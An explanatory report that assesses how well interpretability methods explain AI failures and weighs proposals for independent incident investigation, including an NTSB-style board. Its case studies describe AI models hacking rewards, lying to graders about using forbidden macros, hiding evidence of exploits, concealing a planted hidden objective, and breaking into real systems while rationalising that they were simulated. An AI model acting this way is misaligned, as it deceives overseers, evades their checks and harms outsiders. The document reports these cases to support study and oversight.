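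An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but the model might not use that information. Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* describes emotion probes that Anthropic ran on the model. The reading for "desperation" climbed as the model repeatedly failed at a task, then dropped sharply when it found a reward hack. Vellum takes this as a sign that stress pushed the model into cheating. But repeated failure might have raised the reading and separately led the model to try shortcuts. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by lowering the "desperation" signal in a model that was still failing and counting how often it cheated.

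Probes find only the concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that produces its own list. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them in different strengths:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction and each z is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one token. Training optimizes the SAE to rebuild activations accurately from few features, whether or not people can understand those features. A person or an AI model later labels each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's methods, the features in Claude Mythos Preview included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Šekrst and Geld (2026) caution in *Natural Language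 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a label may describe something that merely accompanies what the feature does.

### Changing the activations

Steering is the most direct way to test a feature. Researchers add the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the feature can influence the behaviour, but it may still have played no part in the incident, because researchers often steer at strengths the model would rarely reach by itself.

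Activation patching stays closer to the model's normal range, because it uses activations from a real run. In the retailer's case, investigators could write a second version of the prompt in which the settings file plainly says that the password belongs to someone else. Suppose the agent's probability of logging in with the password is 0.60 with the original prompt (the "corrupted" run) and 0.10 with the new one (the "clean" run). The investigators run the original prompt again, but at one layer they replace the activations for the password line with those from the clean run. The probability falls to 0.25. The normalised patching effect is:

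(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.25 − 0.60) / (0.10 − 0.60) = 0.70

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. In this invented example, the patch closed 70% of the gap, so those activations carry much of the information about whose password it is.

The result reflects only the differences between the two prompts. If the agent has a general tendency to finish tasks regardless of the consequences, that tendency may produce similar activations in both runs, and patching them would have little effect however much the tendency contributed to the deletion. A value near 0 can also mean that the model holds the same information somewhere else.

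Finding where a model holds information doesn't necessarily show where to repair it. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of removing facts from language models, used patching to find the parts that mattered most for recalling a fact. Patching identified the first block of layers at the token naming the fact's subject. One editing method worked best on that block, but fine-tuning worked best on the last blocks.

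### Tracing a path through the model

An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published an example in 2025, which Šekrst and Geld retell. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

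The graph gave researchers a hypothesis, which they tested by swapping features in the original model. They needed the test because they draw the graph from a more readable replacement, trained to imitate the model's internal steps, and two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The swap reduces this problem, though the features still come from the replacement.

Each graph also took a lot of human work. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were mostly short, while an agent's run can last for days.

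### Putting activations into words

Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second copy receives only that description and predicts the original activation. Training rewards the first copy when this prediction is accurate.

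The researchers measured accuracy as the fraction of variance explained. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect match would score 1. Their NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good match doesn't make the description true. The second copy needs only enough information to identify the activation, just as a misleading nickname can still identify the right person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a supporting experiment on 40 conversations. A scoring model rated true descriptions higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four false claims added, the model rated the true one higher only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

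More training doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard method makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by rewarding true ones near the end of training, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. Their reward also covered only claims that a judge could check against the text, which excludes claims about the model's intentions.

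Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read NLA descriptions for general themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs over several tokens. They also test descriptions with experiments. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. About half the time, the model then ended the line with words that fitted the new rhyme.

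Activation oracles answer questions about activations instead of describing them freely. Researchers train them on tasks with known answers, such as working out what text came before or after a given activation (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). An investigator can ask directly whether the model represented its target as real, but the question can prompt an invented answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up an irrelevant story about memorable brand names.

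An oracle's answer also doesn't indicate how likely it is to be correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate this and found that the best was to have the oracle score a list of possible answers. An investigator can use this method only if the list includes the right answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that some oracles can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, so a negative answer doesn't rule anything out.

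### Faults that researchers planted

Researchers can check an explanation most easily when they caused the fault themselves. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, share 52 flaws. For example, they supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

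Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. Because the successful teams had both, the game couldn't show how much of their success came from studying the model's internals and how much came from searching the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two by giving AI agents different sets of tools for the same task. Agents with an NLA sometimes found the root cause without access to any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably done. Adding SAEs didn't reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. SAEs revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not what the habits had in common. The pretraining data included the invented documents, and agents that could search only that data often found the documents almost immediately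 by searching for "reward model". Adding an NLA didn't help these agents further.

The NLA's success also depended on which layer the researchers studied. They chose one near the middle of the model because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not the reward models behind them. Someone investigating a new failure wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

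Wang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) how training GPT-4o on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated topics. They compared SAE features before and after this training and found several that corresponded to types of character, the most important being a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better. Changing the behaviour in both directions gave unusually good evidence of an internal mechanism. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed the problem. But the researchers knew which training had caused it and had copies of the model from before and after, and a developer investigating an unplanned failure may have neither advantage.

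Other results for SAEs have been discouraging. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple probes recognised harmful requests better than SAE features did, especially with unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and gave SAE research a lower priority. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether SAE features could control which verb GPT-2, a small model from 2019, preferred in a sentence. The researchers replaced the strengths of five features with those from a prompt that called for a different verb. This changed the model's choice in none of 512 prompts with a standard SAE, and in about 9% and 7% with two modified versions.

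### Behaviour that nobody planted

The test most relevant to incident reports used behaviour that had arisen by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited the prompt, collected 30 new responses and checked whether the behaviour had changed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had evidently caused it.

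A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It worked either from the transcript alone or with help from an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions. The agent's score was the chance that it would rate a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across all the settings the researchers tried on Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004. Using other companies' models as the second agent didn't help either.

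Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier to find because they put something out of place in the activations. For example, if the concept of reward models appears in the activations of a model secretly trained to favour chocolate while it writes an omelette recipe, an investigator can notice it and ask why it is there. In the randomNum case, the cause was part of the prompt, so its presence in the activations was unsurprising. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases had NLA output that explicitly linked the two as cause and effect.

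The second agent could only read activations. The researchers didn't allow steering or patching because these come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Their finding is therefore evidence against explaining failures by reading activations alone, but it doesn't show how well interventions would work. It also covers only causes that somebody could remove by editing the prompt. They note that the finding is a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did.

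### Unplanned failures of Anthropic's models

Anthropic has published several cases in which it used evidence from inside a model to examine a failure that nobody had planted. Some involved early versions of models that it corrected or replaced before release.

| Failure | What internal evidence suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages | The model represented the user as a foreign speaker long before it switched | Matching errors in the training data |
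| Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result | It relied on an answer it had already worked out | An attribution graph |
| Mythos Preview hid its use of a forbidden method | It was trying to mislead a grader | A steering test on another model, in an artificial task |
| An early Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit | It was trying to avoid detection | Active SAE features for manipulation, probably from the same case |
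| Mythos 5 attacked real systems it called simulated | It may have had unspoken doubts | Answers to follow-up questions |
| A research model broke into strangers' systems | It may have been making excuses to continue | Answers to follow-up questions |

Language switching is the only one of these cases in which internal evidence led to a cause in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model unexpectedly switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, NLA descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model used it, and rarely to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, these references began before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

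This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Only retraining without those examples would show how much of the switching they caused, but a correct, specific prediction is much stronger evidence than a plausible description.

Anthropic might have reached the same idea without looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two Claude models trained before the NLA work appeared, and asked each for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 included the correct cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The researchers got similar results for the three other cases they took from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Developers may therefore gain more from methods that test likely causes than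 from methods that suggest more of them.

In the case of the ignored tool result, internal evidence helped distinguish deliberate concealment from reliance on an answer the model had already worked out. Testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and they mentioned deception only once the model was already writing its answer. An attribution graph supported this account, since features for a number ending in 91 outweighed those for one ending in 92. The omission was still a failure, but this evidence makes a plan to deceive less likely than the transcript alone might suggest.

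In a training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (short commands that generate longer code). It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar reasoning during the training of Opus 4.8, in cases where the prompt hadn't mentioned grading either. According to Digital Applied (2026), a later system card reported such hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, and active exploitation of it in about 6%.

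To test whether thoughts about grading can affect behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in its system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then had a user ask for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, and it gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the NLA had found the model's belief about what would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker interpretation, that steering gives the model a new instruction. Both interpretations predict the same result, so the experiment shows that this internal state affects the model's choice but doesn't show what kind of state it is.

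### Internal evidence on the break-ins

The investigation of the break-ins by Anthropic's models is the most important case for a duty to explain, because the models harmed outsiders and the company's first explanation had relied on what the models wrote. Anthropic used NLAs and a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word.

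Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions presented the surroundings as real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that they were simulated. The template lens also found signs of uncertainty, such as "probably", slightly more often in sentences that called the surroundings simulated (11.6% of tokens) than in comparable text (8.2%).

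Some of the NLA's descriptions may not be about doubt. For example, when the model was on a payment page, the NLA described the page as real. That might reflect a suspicion that the simulation story was false, or just that the page had loaded properly. To interpret the 19%, one would want to know how often the NLA produces such descriptions when a model is working in an actual simulation.

Investigators also interrupted the run to ask the model whether it might be causing real harm, and Anthropic applied NLAs to its answers. For 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers that denied this, the NLAs repeatedly described the model as justifying its decision to continue. Anthropic notes that this may be innocent, because the model was openly arguing that its surroundings were simulated and the NLA may only have described that argument.

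The internal research model showed the clearest sign of such excuses at one point in the run, after it had established that its internet connection was real. Investigators later asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers it said it would not but carried on anyway, and 10 of these showed the same signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison may be weak, because at most 15 answers to that question were of this kind. If signs were as common in those answers as in the 210, a set of 15 would contain none about 48% of the time.

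Experiments that didn't look inside the model gave much clearer results. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted its evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of actions. So it could recognise the signs, but its earlier actions and writing affected how it interpreted them. The evidence from inside the model added some reason to doubt that its statements were sincere, but it didn't identify a mechanism that caused the attack, and Anthropic considers it inconclusive on its own.

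### Long runs and closed models

The Mythos 5 run contained nearly 1,900 actions, and examining all of it closely would be very expensive. An NLA can write up to about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so describing every token of a one-million-token transcript at just one layer could take up to about 500 million tokens. Investigators have to choose where to look, and they can easily miss something.

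Fraser-Taliente and colleagues missed evidence in this way when they used an NLA to check whether Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected this awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, because the sample usually missed the relevant passage. Even the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the awareness.

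Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation needed by averaging activations over as many as 256 tokens and describing the average. This works for a signal that lasts, such as one present throughout a long passage in which the model is inventing data, but averaging obscures a brief signal. In one test, a model's secret word was easiest to detect at the start of its reply, and the NLA recovered it less often as the averages covered more text. An investigator who didn't know how long a signal would last would have to try averaging over passages of several lengths.

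Outsiders usually can't do any of this with a commercial model, because they need its activations and, to train an NLA, copies of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained NLAs for several open-weight models, so outsiders can at least study the method's errors. For Claude or GPT models, outsiders depend on the developer to run the analysis or give them access. An experiment that only edits the prompt needs much less access. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about $2 each in fees for the investigating model, though they covered single responses rather than runs lasting many hours.

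### How soon this could improve

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not become reliable enough to rule out deception in an advanced model. Nanda still saw it as one useful safeguard among several. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, is more pessimistic, and wrote in a comment on Mythos Preview quoted by Mowshowitz that interpretability could not yet decode a model's preferences "at even the thermostat level".

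Anthropic has since used NLAs on several models before release, and Bazzani and Mossing improved most of their test results by letting an NLA read many layers at once and take earlier tokens into account. But neither these changes nor longer training improved the result most relevant to explaining failures. In that test, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and checked whether an NLA could be used to identify which wrong answers the hints had caused.

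They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfect description of an activation would often fail to identify a cause, and investigators would need to change the activations or the prompt and observe the result. Karvonen and colleagues leave open the more hopeful possibility that the information is there and better tools could extract it. Easier and more precise interventions would help in either case, so progress on them probably indicates when companies could explain failures better than more fluent descriptions do.

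### What a developer could certify today

A developer could honestly certify what it examined and what happened when it changed something. The certification would include the exact model version, the layers and tokens studied, the methods used, and how often each method gives false results on known cases. The developer could report that a concept was active at a certain point, as long as it didn't present this as a cause of the failure. If it had steered or patched the activations, it could also report how much the failure rate changed and whether a random change of the same size had a similar effect.

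For the language switching, Anthropic could certify that it had used evidence from inside the model to find a specific fault in the training data, and that the fault matched the behaviour. It would need to retrain the model before certifying that the fault caused most of the switching. For the ignored calculator, it could certify that two internal methods supported the same explanation, while noting that both are imperfect and that the test covered one sum.

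For the Mythos 5 break-in, Anthropic could certify that it had found weak signs of unspoken doubt and no internal mechanism that explained the attack. It could not certify whether the model sincerely believed its surroundings were a simulation.

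## Proposals for compulsory independent investigation

METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave it access, and their agreement didn't cover how OpenAI had trained the models. Several proposals, some made before the attack, would let outsiders look for causes on terms the developer doesn't set.

### Who controls the investigation

After a failure, a developer can investigate itself or invite an outsider to do so. A law could also require the developer to give access to a state-accredited outside investigator, or give a public board the power to compel evidence.

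| Arrangement | Closest example | Who decides what investigators see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer investigates itself | Anthropic's accounts of its models' break-ins | The developer |
| The developer invites an outsider | METR's work at OpenAI | The developer, by agreement |
| The developer must admit an accredited outsider | Illinois's annual audits from 2028, which check compliance rather than causes | The law |
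| A public board investigates | The US National Transportation Safety Board, for plane crashes | The board, within its legal powers |

Neither the US state laws nor the EU's reporting rules require an independent investigation after an AI incident. California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (the "IVO framework" in CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*). A law could also give accredited verifiers the job of investigating incidents.

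The arrangement matters most when a company would rather not answer. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar led a request for Anthropic to release the logs of its break-ins and answer a list of questions. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs and had failed to fully answer most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. Anthropic had told Casar that its usual safeguards would have prevented the break-ins, but he replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. A week later, Anthropic voluntarily published the results of its reruns, which Casar had also requested.

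OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but they don't have the staff to rerun a model or search its training data.

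### What METR wants investigators to ask

On July 28, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the attack, METR published a framework for outside investigations of such incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, in-depth investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

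Some of METR's questions are about the behaviour itself. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR's remaining questions are about the root cause: whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that strengthened it, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. A report that answered these questions with evidence would be a mechanistic incident report.

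At OpenAI, METR got much less access than its framework calls for.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them supplied for the third visit |
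| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI classifiers run over the training data, to count similar behaviour | Nothing, because the agreement excluded training |
| For the most thorough investigations, retraining without parts of the data | Nothing, because the agreement excluded training |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI was a narrow investigation of this kind, but nobody could make OpenAI agree to a fuller one afterwards.

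### METR at Anthropic

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's break-ins gives METR more time, at least eight weeks, along with access to transcripts and staff. Casar asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full and to name a date. METR had apparently published none by early December 2026.

METR has since published other work on Anthropic, under terms that changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

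On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

The team's first major publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic still controlled the release of evidence and redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

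Redactions like these would do more damage to a report on causes. Suppose METR concluded that a group of training tasks had made a model reckless, and Anthropic removed the description of the tasks. Readers would know that METR had found a cause, but other developers couldn't check whether their own training included similar tasks.

Evaluators who already work inside a company should find causes faster than a team that arrives after an incident. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who had watched the model's training would know which records to ask for. But embedded evaluators still need the company's invitation. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super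 Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which is weaker than a legal duty to admit them.

### What the proposals would require

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and anyone else could report them voluntarily. CSET based the proposal on other industries. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, and that transport boards had turned their findings on root causes into safety measures.

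Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help someone without security expertise to find and exploit software flaws. If such a person did this with the model's help, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even if the user had harmed nobody.

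The agency would then investigate the cause. It would have extensive "black-box" access, meaning it could run the model and study its outputs, and some "white-box" access to the model's internals. It would also receive relevant documentation and technical results. Based on its findings, it could require all relevant developers to improve their safety and security procedures.

Ortega doesn't expect the agency to rely on interpretability to explain incidents. In a footnote to the proposal, Ortega warns that interpretability tools can't yet reliably give the reasons for a model's output, and recommends white-box access only to speed up the black-box investigation. The access METR wants, as The Decoder lists it, doesn't depend on interpreting activations either. Not relying on interpretability is sensible, since reruns and training records have so far produced better evidence than activations.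 Legislators could therefore require investigations of causes without waiting for interpretability to improve.

Ortega's definition of an incident has two weaknesses. Developers write the claims themselves, so a developer that wrote vague claims would have fewer incidents to report. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, and OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for models they use only internally.

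GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from a research organisation, is a response to the recent incidents. It reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI makes seven recommendations:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
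- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report in good faith
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on preserving data would fill the gap that LaRoche found in the state laws. It may also be the most urgent, because an investigator created later couldn't recover transcripts that had already been deleted.

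Arnold and Llerena, who had analysed whether OpenAI had to report the attack, also want a federal investigative body. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, they point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. The body they propose could compel documents and testimony, employ people to examine the systems involved, and work with outside experts such as METR. With outside help, the government wouldn't have to hire every specialist needed to interpret the evidence.

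### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the usual model for such a body. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress created it in 1967 within the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them.

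When a plane crashes, federal regulations require the operator to preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody or releases them. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents.

Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board rely heavily on the companies involved. Under its regulations (Part 831 of Title 49), the board can invite the airline, the manufacturer and others with relevant expertise to join an investigation as parties. The parties supply specialists, help establish the facts and may propose findings, but the board alone decides on the probable cause. People who represent claimants or insurers can't take part.

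The NTSB can determine a probable cause without being certain of it, and the regulations state that the board doesn't investigate to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. It can't regulate the industry or begin enforcement action, so it issues safety recommendations. By September 2025 it had made 15,682 of them to more than 2,500 recipients. The board does have some role in enforcement, because it hears appeals from pilots and mariners against penalties imposed by other agencies.

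US law also bars litigants from using any part of a board report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident (49 U.S.C. § 1154). The bar does not cover the investigators' factual reports, so victims can still use the facts, but not the board's conclusion about the cause.

Under this system, OpenAI, Hugging Face and perhaps the creators of ExploitGym would be parties to an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's engineers would explain the training records, but the board would choose the questions and write the conclusions. OpenAI could still influence the outcome by deciding which engineers to send and which records to mention, so the board would need enough expertise of its own to notice what was missing.

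Ortega's agency would both find the cause and order changes, whereas in aviation the NTSB recommends changes and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. A single agency could act faster, but developers might tell it less. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both learning and accountability could require several separate systems. One of these could be a board that looks for causes, while state attorneys general continued to pursue violations with their own evidence.

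### The wreckage and the flight recorder

The closest equivalent to wreckage is the model's weights, together with the files, tools and websites it used. Investigators can copy the weights exactly and put the model through the same situation thousands of times, an advantage over crash investigators, who cannot repeat a crash with the same plane.

This advantage depends on developers keeping the weights and letting investigators use them. A law could require developers to keep the exact version involved in an incident and make it available in a secure environment. Investigators would probably have to work on the developer's own computers, since moving a dangerous model elsewhere would give thieves another target.

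The surroundings are harder to preserve than the model, and investigators can only approximate any web pages that nobody saved.

Transcripts are the closest equivalent to a flight recorder, but a flight recorder takes its readings from the aircraft's instruments, while an agent writes much of its own transcript and can sometimes falsify the rest. METR found falsified records in only a small share of the transcripts and checked agents' messages against other data, so noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* goes too far in discussing this problem under the heading "The transcript is not evidence". A better conclusion is that developers should record tool use and network traffic with software that the agent can't reach.

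The recorder doesn't need to store activations, because investigators who have the weights and the exact text that went into the model can run it through again and recover almost the same activations. Text also takes up far less space. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, at roughly four bytes per token, the text would take up about 26 gigabytes. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, the activations for the same text would take up about 13 million gigabytes.

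Text from customers is harder to keep than text from tests, because it may contain medical records or trade secrets. But most of the serious incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened in tests, so a law could start by requiring developers to keep complete records of tests.

Air crashes are also much easier to notice and trace than AI incidents. People know that a plane is missing and who operated it, but Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, and Anthropic took months to find its models' break-ins. A board can't investigate an incident that nobody has detected or traced to a developer, so GovAI's recommendation on attribution matters.

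Other industries improve detection by collecting reports from many people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, according to Wei and Heim. They also cite a study that estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. For AI, the equivalent would be collecting reports from hacked companies, contractors who build tests, customers and developers' own employees. Eight of the nine industries Wei and Heim studied have reporting systems beyond independent databases, so relying mainly on databases compiled by volunteers would be unusual.

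Investigators also understand the evidence from aviation accidents better than the evidence from AI failures. The NTSB employs specialists in metallurgy, engineering and human performance, and has investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents. An engineer can often recognise metal fatigue from the surface of a broken part. Nothing in a model's weights is yet as easy to recognise, so an AI board would depend more on experiments and would have to report more often that it hadn't found the cause.

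### Who would do the work

The main practical objection to an AI board is that few people could staff it. The NTSB, which had 416 employees in September 2025, takes on more than 1,300 domestic accidents and incidents a year and assists with about 450 foreign ones. By comparison, METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI.

An AI board could be much smaller than the NTSB if it investigated only the worst incidents. Ten investigations a year, each needing eight people for six months, would require 40 full-time investigators. For 2027, the NTSB requested $145 million for the equivalent of 445 full-time employees, or about $326,000 each including overheads. At that rate, 40 investigators would cost about $13 million a year. If each investigation used as much AI as METR's did at OpenAI, that would add $4 million. Even if specialists cost three times as much as the NTSB's average employee,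 the total would be less than $45 million a year.

Money therefore seems a smaller obstacle than recruitment. Most of the people best able to investigate training work for developers, and a board that hired them would have to manage conflicts of interest arising from their shares in those companies and their loyalty to former colleagues. A public board also depends on politics. The NTSB's staff fell from 445 in the 2024 financial year because of departures and a federal hiring freeze.

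Investigators would have to protect what they saw, including weights, unfixed software flaws, and transcripts showing how to exploit them. If an incident involved classified systems, investigators would need security clearances, which can take months to obtain, so a board would have to clear people in advance. Attackers also target independent organisations. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

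Private investigators don't solve the problem of independence. In the six months to August, METR raised about $71 million in commitments for work that includes investigating incidents, but it still depends on companies' goodwill, as it acknowledged in its report on OpenAI.

Other evaluators depend on developers for money as well as access. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators also shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. A levy on all frontier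 developers, paid to a public body that assigned the investigators, would come closer to meeting those criteria.

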